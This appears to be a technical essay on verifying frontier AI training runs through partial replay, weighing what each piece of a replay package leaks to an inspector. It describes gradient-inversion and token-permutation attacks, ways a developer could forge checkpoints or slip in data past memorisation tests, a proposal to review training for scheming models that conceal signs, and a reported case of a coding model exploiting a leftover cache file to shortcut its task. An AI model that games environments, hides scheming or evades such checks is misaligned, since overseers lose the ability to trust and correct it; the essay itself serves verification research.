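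The difference between two checkpoints reflects the data used to train the model between them. This reveals little extra about a segment that the inspector replays if the inspector already has its batches, but it can also expose information about the segments between replays. Suppose an inspector replays steps 40,000 to 41,000 and later steps 70,000 to 71,000. The difference between the checkpoints at 41,000 and 70,000 reflects 29,000 steps of data that the developer never handed over. In the original proof-of-learning procedure, the inspector receives every saved checkpoint, so this exposure covers the whole run.

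### What the optimizer state adds

Adam's average gradient, m, smooths the direction of the update, so one unusual batch has little effect on it. The average squared gradient, v, evens out the size of the steps, so a weight whose gradient is always 2 and a weight whose gradient is always 0.002 both move by about the learning rate at each step.

Someone who holds the weights, both averages and the rest of the package can resume the run exactly where it stopped. Without the averages, they can still train the model further, but the first steps will differ from those the developer would have taken. Morris and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned published GPT-2 and Llama weights, which come without the original averages. The optimizer state is therefore only a convenience to a thief, but a faithful replay requires it.

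The optimizer state may also reveal something about data outside the segment. At the start of a segment, m is a weighted sum of the gradients from earlier batches. The latest batch has 10% of the weight, the latest ten have 65%, and the latest 44 have 99%. The inspector does not need those batches for the replay and may never receive them.

An attacker can sometimes turn gradients back into text. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack on federated learning, in which participants keep their data private and send only gradients to a central server. The gradient of an attention layer's weight matrix is built from the vectors that represent the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than the model has dimensions (the length of each vector), those vectors occupy only part of the space. The attacker can check which tokens in the vocabulary fit into that part, then do the same for progressively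 longer sequences. With Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the attack recovered batches of up to 128 short texts almost perfectly. With the smallest GPT-2, which has 768, it largely failed on batches of that size, because the vectors filled the whole space and every token passed the check.

Batch size has a similar effect on other attacks. In the *MineGrad* (2026) experiments, an attack on a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources recovered 98% to 100% of the tokens from batches of 8 texts but only 42% to 52% from batches of 64. Rounding the numbers is not a dependable defence, since *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) recovered text from gradients with reduced precision or added noise, including on models as recent as Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

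A frontier pretraining batch is far too large for these attacks. Even if the model had 20,000 dimensions, a batch of 16 million tokens would have 800 times as many tokens as dimensions, and m mixes dozens of such batches. In a small fine-tuning run, if only a few short batches have gone into m, an attacker could in principle apply the same check to it, because a weighted sum of gradients keeps the structure that the attack depends on. I infer this from the mathematics, since the published attacks work on gradients or weight updates and not on Adam's averages.

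### Could the developer keep the optimizer state back?

Since the averages come from earlier gradients, the inspector could try to rebuild them with a warm-up. The inspector would load the weights from some way before the segment, start with empty averages, and train on the real batches until the averages had built up. How long this takes depends on how quickly the averages discount old gradients. The table gives the share of the original average still missing after warm-ups of different lengths, with typical settings. Muon, in the last column, is a newer optimizer described below.

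| Warm-up steps | Adam, average gradient (0.9) | Adam, average square (0.999) | Muon, average gradient (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 60% |
| 90 | under 0.01% | 91% | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 37% | practically zero |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.7% | practically zero |

Adam's running average of squared gradients is the difficult part to rebuild. Suppose that for one weight this average was 4 when the warm-up began, and the squared gradients have been about 1 since then. After 1,000 steps, the developer's average is 0.37 × 4 + 0.63 × 1, or about 2.1, while the inspector's, after Adam's usual correction for starting at zero, is about 1. Adam divides the update by the square root of this average, so the inspector's next step for this weight would be about 45% too large. After 5,000 steps the averages are about 1.02 and 1, and the step is only about 1% too large. If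 the squared gradients had stayed at the same level throughout, a warm-up of 1,000 steps would have worked almost as well as one of 5,000.

During a long warm-up, the weights also drift from the real ones because the first steps use the wrong averages. When the warm-up ends, the inspector can correct the weights by loading the declared ones for the start of the segment and keeping the rebuilt averages. But those averages are still approximate, because the gradients used to build them came from slightly wrong weights. This rules out a bitwise match. A tolerance match might still succeed, but only with a looser tolerance.

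The warm-up also requires the developer to reveal more data and weights. In the hypothetical run, the averages take up 8 TB. To avoid sharing them, the developer would have to provide 5,000 more batches, or about 240 GB of training data on top of the 48 GB for the segment, and another 4 TB of weights from the start of the warm-up. The inspector would compute 6,000 steps to check 1,000. If the developer also supplied the four checkpoints within the warm-up, so that the inspector could correct the drift every 1,000 steps, that would add 16 TB of weights. For most developers this would be worse than sharing the averages, since the data and extra checkpoints are likely to be more sensitive.

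Only the first segment of a training run can be re-executed without a starting checkpoint. The optimizer's averages are empty at step zero, and if the developer generated the starting weights from a seed, as Choi and colleagues propose, the inspector can generate them too. The model this segment produces is an early one of little value. The inspector can also start with empty averages at the beginning of fine-tuning if the developer resets them there, but then needs the finished base model.

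The choice of optimizer can make the state much easier to rebuild. Muon, introduced in 2024 for the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers, keeps an average of past gradients for each weight but doesn't need Adam's average of their squares. Instead, it adjusts each matrix of averages before an update so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. For the hypothetical model, this would cut the optimizer state from 8 TB to about 4 TB. At the usual setting of 0.95, a warm-up of 90 steps leaves about 1% of the original average missing, and the weights have much less time to drift than with Adam. Developers generally still use Adam for some of the weights, such as the token table, and those weights still have the slow average of squares. With either optimizer, a bitwise match still requires the exact state.

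## What do the training batches and their order reveal?

The batches for a 1,000-step segment of the hypothetical run take up 48 GB, less than half a percent of the package. They contain the training text itself as token numbers, whereas the weights contain it only indirectly. Anyone with the tokenizer can turn the batches back into documents without a special attack.

A batch is a set of token sequences, with markers for document boundaries and for any tokens the loss should skip. The replay needs the batches in their original order, but the order of sequences within a batch matters much less. The gradient is an average over the whole batch, so swapping two sequences changes only the rounding, which could prevent a bitwise match but would hardly affect a match within a tolerance.

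The developer can withhold the filtering code and the record of where each document came from, but not the filtered text itself, in its final format and in the proportions the developer chose.

### Estimating the mixture from one batch

A batch of 16 million tokens holds about 16,000 documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. Suppose the developer drew them at random from a mixture in which one source, such as computer code, has a share p. In a batch of n documents, the observed share typically misses the true one by

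√( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.1 and n = 16,000, the standard error is 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points, so the share would fall between 9.5% and 10.5% in about 95% of batches. Huang and colleagues' estimates from the weights of small models were much less precise, with average errors of several percentage points.

| True share of the source | Its documents in one batch | Standard error from one batch | Its documents in 1,000 steps |
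|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 0.24 points | 1.6 million |
| 1% | 160 | 0.08 points | 160,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.6 | 0.008 points | 1,600 |
| 0.0001% | 0.016 | too few to estimate | 16 |

One step is therefore enough for the main ingredients, and the other 999 steps mostly add detail about the small ones.

The formula assumes documents are about the same length, and long ones make the estimate less accurate. If 10% of the tokens came from whole books of 100,000 tokens each, a batch would contain only about 16 books, and chance alone would often move the books' share by 2.5 percentage points. Cutting the books into sequences of 8,000 tokens and shuffling them would reduce the error to about 0.7 points.

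The inspector also has to sort the documents by source, since the batch has no labels. Code and court judgments are easy to recognise, but pages from two different web crawls may look alike. Examining more batches does not correct sorting errors. If the inspector wrongly counts 2% of all other documents as code, a true code share of 10% will look like 11.8%.

### What a sample misses

A sampled segment can miss a small collection of documents. If 50 documents on one subject are scattered at random through the run, a segment that covers 1% of the run has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

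A sample from a single pass through the data does not show how large the dataset is. The developer may have to declare the number of steps, and so the number of tokens processed, but some of those tokens may be repeats. With segments from two different passes, the inspector can estimate the dataset's size from the overlap. Suppose the hypothetical run went twice through 800 million documents, and the inspector holds 16 million documents from each pass. About 320,000 will appear in both samples, which gives an estimate of 16 million × 16 million / 320,000 = 800 million documents.

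The batches also leave out the data the developer discarded, but the inspector can sometimes notice a gap. If a subject makes up 0.05% of the public web, a 1,000-step segment drawn from unfiltered web pages should contain about 8,000 documents on it, and finding none would be strong evidence of a filter. A rival could also train a classifier to distinguish the developer's web pages from an ordinary crawl. The classifier might roughly imitate the filter, but the rival would not learn what else the developer tried or how much the filter helped.

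### What the order adds

These estimates describe the whole run only if the developer shuffled the data. If the developer used a curriculum, an order chosen to help the model learn, a batch shows only the mixture at that stage. An inspector who replays ten segments from different parts of the run can then estimate the mixture at ten stages and see how it changed. For a source with a 10% share, each estimate has a standard error below 0.01 percentage points, so the inspector would clearly see, for example, that the developer had doubled the share of mathematics in the second half.

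The batches also reveal some of the documents the developer repeated. Suppose the developer used its best documents five times each, at random points in the run, and everything else once. If the inspector's segments cover a tenth of the run, about 8% of the best documents will appear in them at least twice, and no others will. The inspector can then study these documents to see what the developer considered worth repeating.

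An inspector will find it harder to measure how much of the text came from another AI model. Some synthetic text is easy to spot because thousands of documents follow the same template, and an inspector can sometimes match a rewritten page to its original on the web. But well-varied synthetic text may pass for human writing. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also be hard to detect for this reason. A developer that had distilled a competitor's model would have an extra reason to withhold the batches.

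### Why developers guard this work

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, includes data work among the techniques that AI companies may need to protect. Its examples are methods for cleaning and filtering text at scale, producing synthetic data and distilling models. Its definition of an algorithmic insight excludes raw datasets, so the 48 GB of tokens is not itself an insight, but a capable rival could infer several insights from them.

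They argue that a better way to curate data may be more valuable than a stolen model in some respects, because a company can use it for several generations of models. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation, and attribute this partly to algorithmic techniques, including distillation. But a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

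They also describe how an imaginary company might handle such knowledge internally. At the third of five security levels, a member of the data team who needs to know how a training recipe depends on the mix of data gets a cleaned-up summary from a colleague, and the company logs the transfer. A replay package would contain the mix itself and the settings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. Their report explains why developers worry about losing data work, but it does not try to measure what any particular technique is worth, so it doesn't show how much a rival would gain from one segment.

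### Checking the data without a full replay

Choi and colleagues developed their memorisation test as a cheaper check than replay. For a data item d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen data) − (loss on d)

M is the model's average loss on unseen text minus its loss on a piece of text d, so it is positive if the model predicts d better than unseen text. The unseen text comes from a part of the dataset that the developer sets aside and never trains on. The inspector calculates M at the checkpoints before and after a segment and checks whether it increased. For example, suppose the average loss on unseen text falls from 3.00 to 2.95, while the loss on d falls from 3.00 to 2.90. M then rises from 0 to 0.05, which suggests that the model trained on d during the segment.

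In their GPT-2 run, M rose by only a few hundredths on average, so the test has to combine many items. They were also able to try the test on Pythia because its developers had published the exact data order and the checkpoints.

The test can also put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The inspector finds the increase in M that 10% of unseen items fall below, then counts how many declared items fall below the same threshold. Skipped items behave like unseen ones, so if the developer skipped everything, about 10% of declared items would fall below it. If only 3% do, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the data. In simulations that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, this bound consistently separated honest segments from dishonest ones, even when the inspector looked at only 1% of the data. A high bound does not prove cheating, so the inspector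 would replay that segment.

Two experiments simulated forged checkpoints. In one, the developer joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. The model after the join showed no trace of the earlier data, whereas a model from a genuine run forgets such data gradually. In the other, the developer invented checkpoints by averaging two real ones. These could give a smooth curve of loss on unseen data, but they lacked the usual rise in M.

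The test failed to detect secret additions. When the simulated developer added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% more data as code from GitHub, the declared items looked normal. The extra training moved the weights further than in neighbouring segments, which would prompt a replay. A modest addition to a few segments could escape both the test and the comparison of weight changes.

For each segment, the inspector calculates the loss on 1% of the declared items at two checkpoints, on another 1% drawn from the whole run and on 1% of the unseen items. That is 4% as many loss calculations as the training needed. Calculating a loss without a gradient takes about a third as much compute as a training computation, so the total is about 1.3% of the training compute, excluding any replays.

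This test takes less compute than replaying ten complete segments, but it reveals more about the curriculum if the inspector handles the documents and checkpoints directly. Applied to the whole hypothetical run, it needs every checkpoint and 1% of the documents in every segment. That sample totals 16 billion tokens, as much text as one complete segment, but it is spread across the run. With 160,000 sampled documents per segment, the inspector could estimate a data category's 10% share to within about 0.08 percentage points at each of 100 stages.

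### A fixed random order

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting data and code designed to fool partial re-execution among the unsolved research problems. Choi and colleagues' defence is the data-dependent seed described earlier. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer has to choose all the data before knowing any of the weights.

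The inspector can test the declared order without replaying the segment. If the order is false, M should increase no more for the items declared for a segment than for other training data, so about half of those items should show an increase above the overall median. If 60 out of 100 do, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is about 3%, and the inspector can combine the evidence from many checkpoints. The test shows which segment an item belongs to, but only a replay can check its position within the segment.

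Choi and colleagues' method still allows the order generator to repeat data or follow a randomised curriculum, and a developer that receives its data in stages can calculate a new seed for each stage. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data (rollouts) during the run.

Requiring the training data to be in random order makes forgery harder, but it also makes every batch a representative sample of its stage of training. An inspector can therefore estimate the developer's data mixture more easily.

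### Committing to every batch and opening a few

The simplest way to let an inspector recompute the seed is to hand over the hash of every document, about 51 GB for 1.6 billion documents. The list reveals how many documents there are. It also allows a guessing attack, in which the inspector hashes a public document and looks for the result in the list. They could check the dataset for a whole library of pirated books this way, provided the copies were identical to the last character.

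With a Merkle tree, the developer can commit to the batches without handing over the full list. The developer hashes each batch, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single 32-byte hash, the root, is left. Publishing the root commits the developer to every batch and its position. If the inspector later asks for one of 100,000 batches, the developer supplies the batch and the 17 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root (544 bytes). The inspector recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. For 1,000 consecutive batches, the developer supplies at most 34 hashes, or about 1 KB, along with the batches.

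The memorisation test needs individual documents, so the developer would build the tree from documents instead of batches. Each opened document would come with at most 31 hashes. Some of those belong to neighbouring documents, whose contents the inspector could try to guess, so the developer should add a secret random string, called a salt, to each document before hashing it. Salts give a dishonest developer more chances to get a convenient order, but each attempt produces another random-looking order.

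Choi and colleagues suggest in a footnote using a Merkle tree to compute the seed, so that the developer reveals only the necessary data. They didn't develop or test the idea. The inspector would still need the number of documents to recompute the random order.

The commitment prevents the developer from changing the batches after learning which ones the inspector wants, but only a replay or a statistical test can provide evidence that the model trained on them. The commitment also protects the unopened documents much better than it protects the data mixture. If the batches are in random order and the inspector opens 10% of them, the documents in the other 90% stay secret, but the opened batches show almost exactly what proportions of each kind of data the rest contain.

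### Could the developer hide the words?

The replay works on token numbers, so a developer could try to hide what they stand for. For example, if token 17 stands for "cat", the developer could change its number to 905 in all the batches and move row 17 of the input table to row 905, along with the corresponding part of the output table. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves that such a change leaves the model's probabilities the same.

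The same should be true of training. Equal probabilities give equal losses, so each row gets the same gradient as before, only in a new place. Adam updates every weight separately, so its averages move with the rows. Choi and colleagues make a similar argument about reordering the units inside a network and expect it to hold for all common optimizers. Rounding can differ, however, because the new numbering changes the order of the sum over the vocabulary used to compute the probabilities. The developer can avoid this by using the secret numbering from the first step of the run.

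Some research on private chatbot use suggests that renumbering tokens could hide the text they encode. In *AlienLM*, Kim and Kang (2026) replaced the tokens in users' messages according to a secret table and fine-tuned the model to understand the result. Matching tokens by frequency recovered less than 0.01% of the table, and comparing the model's weights recovered about 0.11%. But they paired tokens with similar meanings, which makes the table harder to reconstruct from the weights, so a random renumbering may be easier to reverse.

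*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) renumbers tokens with a random table and also disguises the weights with noise and other transformations. An attacker who knew the frequencies of the private text matched only 16.5% of tokens when allowed 100 guesses for each. With half the noise on the input table, an attacker who had the original weights recovered over 30% of the tokens. A faithful replay cannot use such noise because it has to reproduce the developer's arithmetic. With renumbering alone, only the positions of the input table's rows change, so anyone who obtained the original checkpoint could match them at once.

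A replay also gives an attacker more text than a few private messages would, since one segment contains 16 billion tokens of running text. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025) describes how an attacker could use word frequencies, grammar rules and a strong language model to score guesses at a secret numbering of the tokens. Well-known documents are probably an even greater weakness. In "to be or not to be", the first two tokens repeat at the end, whatever their numbers are. The pattern of repeats in a long document is almost unique, and renumbering does not change it. If the inspector knows how the tokenizer divides text, a search for the patterns of public-domain novels and encyclopedia articles should find matches, and each match reveals the numbers of all the tokens in that document.

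In Kim and Kang's tests, 1,000 known passages covered about 20,000 different tokens, less than 16% of the vocabulary, and revealed nothing about the rest. But common tokens make up most of any text, so an inspector who could decode those tokens could probably read most of an ordinary page.

The enormous number of possible numberings offers little protection. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from a model's scrambled internal values by testing one token at a time instead of searching through every arrangement. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) broke a scheme that reshuffles stored values for each block of text. They sent in a prompt of one repeated token, so the possible shuffles produced only as many different results as there were tokens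 in a block. By comparing these results, they learned the scheme's other secrets and then recovered every token in other users' blocks, but not the tokens' order.

Both attacks required the model's public weights and vocabulary, so they do not transfer directly to a private model with a secret numbering. But the weakness Yi and colleagues identify still applies. Their attack worked on other users' text because the scheme kept using the same secrets, and changing some of them regularly stopped it. A developer cannot change the numbering within a segment, because every batch has to fit the numbering in the weights. Renumbering also does not hide the lengths of documents or how often they recur, and it would prevent an inspector from reading the batches to enforce a rule on their content.

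## What changes when the segment is reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of its training text during the run, whereas pretraining uses text that exists before the run begins. The developer sets a task, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a software bug, and the model makes several attempts at it, called rollouts. A grader, which may be a set of software tests or another AI model with a marking guide, scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

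In several common methods, as Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, a rollout y for a task x contributes this to the update:

w · (r − p) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the rollout's score (1 for success, 0 for failure), p is the average score of the attempts at that task, and w is a multiplier that differs between methods. The last factor is the direction to move the model's weights to make y more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, p is 0.25, so r − p is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

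Few public figures show what share of a frontier run goes to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, found that it began as a small part of the total and then grew much faster than pretraining. In January 2026, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel reported that the leading laboratories were concentrating on scaling it further. Cursor, which makes coding tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on another company's open model, and 85% of the computation went to Cursor's own training, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. That figure seems to include training other than reinforcement learning.

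The best detailed accounts cover open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the computation behind Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion weights. In the final run of the reasoning version, the stage that was mostly reinforcement learning took about 8% of the GPU-hours. Generating the rollouts used 87% of that stage's energy.

### Replaying the update, the generation and the scoring

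An inspector can re-execute the weight updates alone, or also check how the model generated the rollouts and how the grader scored them. Every option needs the same training state, settings and step function as a pretraining replay, and each further check needs more of the developer's material.

| What the inspector replays | Additional items | What a match supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
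| The update | Rollouts in their batches, scores, recorded token probabilities | These rollouts and scores lead to the declared checkpoint | Whether the declared model wrote the rollouts, and whether the scores are genuine |
| The generation | Sampling seeds, the model version that wrote each token | The declared model wrote these rollouts | Whether the scores are genuine |
| The scoring | Task environments, graders, tool outputs | The declared graders gave these scores | Whether the graders reward what the developer says they reward |

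The update replay needs the recorded probabilities when the model that wrote a rollout differs from the model that trains on it, because the training program may correct for the difference. If the model that wrote the rollout gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current model gives it 0.30, the program multiplies that token's contribution by the ratio of the two, 1.5. Sheng and colleagues cap this ratio at 2.

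Some methods need more inputs to replay. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point in a rollout where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools when it had called one that didn't exist. Cursor then trained the model, without the hint, towards the probabilities it gave with the hint. An inspector would need these hints to replay the update, and they describe in plain words the behaviour the developer wanted to change.

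Replaying updates on stored rollouts is also less stable than replaying pretraining. Subtracting the average score doesn't change the average update while the replayed model is identical to the one that wrote the rollouts. Once the two differ slightly, the subtraction pushes the replayed model further from the original. Sheng and colleagues replayed the reinforcement learning of a 1.7-billion-weight model from its saved rollouts, with the same scores and settings. The replayed model's score on a maths test rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With the probability correction, the replay followed the original until about step 600, then dropped sharply.

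Sheng and colleagues point out that fully deterministic updates would reproduce the run exactly. An inspector who relies on a tolerance match would probably need very short segments, because an honest replay could go badly wrong within 100 steps. The experiment measured test scores and output probabilities, not the distance between weights, so it does not show how short the segments would need to be.

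Even a perfect replay of the updates can't show whether the scores are genuine. Suppose a developer claims to reward correct answers but secretly gives higher scores to answers that favour a sponsor. The inspector's machine would use the false scores, do the same arithmetic as the developer and reach the same checkpoint. A forger might also be able to steer the weights by adjusting one number per rollout, its score.

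### Checking who wrote the rollouts

A model uses a pseudorandom number to sample each token from its predicted probabilities, so the weights, task, seed and numerical environment together determine the whole rollout. Regenerating a rollout is a fragile test because a rounding difference can change one token, and everything after it then differs. The Olmo 3 reasoning model's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. If rounding had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing each token, about 63% of 10,000-token rollouts would come out differently.

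An inspector could instead feed the recorded rollout to the declared model and check, token by token, whether sampling with the seed would have produced the recorded token. A rounding difference would then count as one mismatch and would not affect the checks on later tokens. This is also much faster than generating the rollout again, because the machine can process all the recorded tokens at once. Morrison and colleagues report that generating the rollouts took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step.

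This shortcut works best if the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate the same probabilities. The probabilities usually differ slightly, even with identical weights, which can destabilise both training and a replay. In 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed reducing the mismatch by using FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds less coarsely than the one developers usually choose. If the arithmetic were fully identical, the inspector could recalculate the token probabilities, and the developer would not have to record them.

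Repeatable generation is a separate and perhaps easier goal. Baker and colleagues think developers can control the hardware's random behaviour during generation at low cost. But a generation program that gives the same output every time can still produce different results from the training program.

Asynchronous training complicates the record. Because generation is slow, the chips that write rollouts often keep working while other chips update the weights. Olmo 3's developers did this and also replaced the weights in the middle of rollouts, so one rollout could come from several versions of the model. The developer has to record which version wrote each token and which rollouts went into each batch, since a batch's contents can depend on which rollouts finished first.

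The starting checkpoint may be too recent to check the first rollouts. Suppose an inspector begins at step 500 and rollouts can be up to five steps old. Some of the first batch came from the models at steps 495 to 499. For the hypothetical 1-trillion-weight model, those five extra sets of weights would take up 20 TB. The inspector could avoid needing them by leaving rollout generation unchecked until step 505, when every rollout comes from a version that the replay has produced. But those versions are exact only if the replay matches the original run bit for bit.

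### Checking the scores

To repeat the scoring, the inspector needs the task environment, meaning the setting the model acts in and the actions it can take there. If the task is to fix a software bug, this might be a copy of the code, an operating system and a set of tests. Tests are usually easy to run again. If another AI model did the grading, the inspector also needs its weights and marking guide. The inspector cannot repeat some steps, such as a web search whose results have since changed, and has to accept the recorded output.

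Regrading a random sample of rollouts, like re-executing sampled segments, catches widespread cheating but can miss rare cheating. With 50 rollouts, the chance of finding at least one false score is 99.5% if a tenth of the scores are false and about 5% if one in 1,000 is. The developer would reveal at most 50 tasks and their graders for such a check. Regrading doesn't expose a biased grader, which gives the same biased score when it runs again, so someone also has to examine what the grader rewards.

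### Why the developer cannot fix the data in advance

Shavit and Baker et al. point out that reinforcement learning makes it hard to commit to the data before the run or to fix a random order for them. The rollouts for step 500 depend on the weights after step 499, so they can't be generated in advance.

Even the list of tasks can change during a run. Cursor chose and created harder tasks while Composer 2.5 was training, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. A developer could still commit to its settings, graders and initial tasks beforehand.

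As a remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help a forger. The developer could hand over the program that produced the data, and a capable AI model could look for suspicious features in the data. They caution that the program may itself be malicious and need an audit.

They also suggest, in a footnote, making outputs depend on a value from the inspector. For reinforcement learning, the developer could publish a hash of the current weights, receive a random number from the inspector, and use that number to set the sampling seeds for the next rollouts. The developer could not then write the rollouts early, or write thousands and keep only those that suit a forgery. But the inspector, or a device the inspector trusts, would have to take part throughout the run, whereas in the pretraining designs the inspector can wait until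 the run is over.

### What a batch of rollouts is worth

A model can learn from another model's rollouts much of what that model has learned. Sheng and colleagues trained the original base model to imitate the saved rollouts as ordinary text, ignoring the scores and keeping the wrong answers. Using rollouts from only the last of 1,000 batches, this model came within one percentage point of the reinforcement-learning result on each of three benchmarks. On logic puzzles, the gap shrank from 71.9 points to 0.9.

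A weaker model with 360 million weights needed the last 50 batches to come equally close. The rollouts were also useful for training a different model. A 0.6-billion-weight model trained on the last batch from the 1.7-billion-weight model did about as well on two maths tests as when it was trained on fresh answers from the fully trained larger model. On two harder tests, it did worse than with the fresh answers when allowed many attempts. These results come from small models answering maths, science and logic questions, and skill at longer tasks that use tools may be harder to pass on this way.

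The last batch in the maths experiment had 4,096 rollouts. At Olmo 3's average length, a batch that size would be about 120 MB, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the hypothetical model's training state. A sealed machine that protected the weights but leaked one late batch could therefore still reveal a lot.

Rollouts also show how the model reasons and cheats. Cursor describes a task in which Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code from it. In another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it was meant to infer. Cursor found these cases by using AI agents to monitor the training. An inspector who read such rollouts would learn about flaws in the environments as well as about the model.

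### What environments and graders cost

The prices developers pay give some idea of what the environments are worth. Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Most put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare examples at $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

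Two of the founders interviewed said developers pay about four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. That premium roughly measures how much developers value secrecy. Non-exclusive environments are less sensitive, since a competitor may already have bought them. Some developers build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

In addition to the cost of the tasks themselves, Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computation per task during training. Someone who stole the environments would still have to pay for that computation, but someone who stole good rollouts could skip much of it.

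A short segment can reveal a large share of the tasks because developers use them repeatedly. Suppose a developer has 100,000 tasks and each step draws 256 of them at random. A 50-step segment would include about 12% of the tasks, and a 1,000-step segment about 92%. Replaying the update alone gives the inspector the task descriptions and pass rates. The pass rates show how the developer sets the difficulty, which Barber and Denain's interviewees consider important. The inspector sees the hidden tests and marking guides only if they also replay the scoring.

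### A safety case for looking at the same material

Some safety researchers have a different reason for wanting outsiders to see these materials. They are concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes independent reviews of the later stages of training. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training and conceal them by the end, so tests of the finished model could miss it. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but considers it likely.

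The proposal begins with tests of intermediate checkpoints, which require no training data. Deeper reviews would examine environments, grading models and rollouts. Reviewers would also see a record of the developer's choices, such as any decision to respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking examples. To interpret the rollouts, they would need to know settings such as the number of attempts per task and how the developer handles bad attempts.

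Apollo Research separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as a design detail. For bulk secrets, it suggests keeping the analysis on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave. Sheng and colleagues' results suggest that this limit would have to be strict for late rollouts. The usual protection for short secrets is a confidentiality agreement, which may be enough between companies but would reassure few rival states.

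Developers could begin with an old run, or share only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. They could also run the reviewer's grading instructions themselves and return only the scores, although Apollo Research expects reviewers to need some raw data to improve those instructions. Apollo intends to do such assessments itself. In October 2026 it published another proposal, for embedded evaluators with lasting, deep access to developers.

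A reviewer who reads rollouts has to trust that the developer supplied the real ones. An update replay could test this by checking whether training on them turns one checkpoint into the next. The developer could then use much of the same package for both the review and the replay.

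## What do the architecture and the hyperparameter schedules reveal?

Every replay runs the developer's step function, whether the segment comes from pretraining or reinforcement learning. A person could describe the function's main ideas in a few pages, so limiting how much data leaves the sealed machine does little to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that small insights are the hardest to secure because one person can memorise them. Some of the most valuable insights are small, such as the attention mechanism in today's language models.

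### Inside the step function

DeepSeek's published designs show what a step function contains. V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 61 layers, each of which represents a token as 7,168 numbers. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, so DeepSeek alternates between two variants that take less. One merges every 4 tokens into a single entry and compares each token with only the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant. The other merges every 128 tokens into a single entry and compares each token with all the entries.

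Each layer also has 384 experts, which are small sub-networks, and a router that picks six of them for each token. As a result, only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights are used for any one token. The loss has three terms. The main one scores the prediction of the next token, another scores a prediction one token further ahead, and a third discourages the router from sending most of a text to the same few experts. The update rule is Muon for most weights and a version of Adam for the rest. The function also fixes the number formats, such as 4-bit numbers for the experts' weights in the later stage of training, and caps certain internal values at 10 to prevent instability.

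The tensor shapes in a checkpoint would show that the model has 384 experts. A replay also needs the number of experts that work on each token (six), the number of entries each token reads, the weighting of the loss terms and the cut-offs, none of which the shapes would show.

Every training step uses the architecture, so a single segment reveals all of it except any parts the developer switches on later. The segment also reveals constants such as Muon's averaging factor. DeepSeek trained the smaller V4-Flash with ordinary attention for the first 1 trillion of its 32 trillion tokens, then switched to a kind that takes less compute. A segment from that first stage would not need the code for the second kind of attention, so the developer could remove it from the package.

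### What the details are worth in computation

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba measured the effect of one such choice in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). They trained three 25-billion-weight models that differed mainly in how the layers use earlier text. The model with ordinary attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine tests. Limiting three of every four layers to the last 128 tokens raised the average to 51.2%. Giving those layers a fixed-size memory that summarises all earlier text raised it to 53.8%.

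The team then combined this with other changes in a model of 125 billion weights. The model beat a predecessor three times its size on eight of 14 tests, trailed it by at most 2.6 points on the others, and took about a ninth of the computation to train. That reduction comes from all the changes together, including training on a third as many tokens, so it does not show how much any one change contributed.

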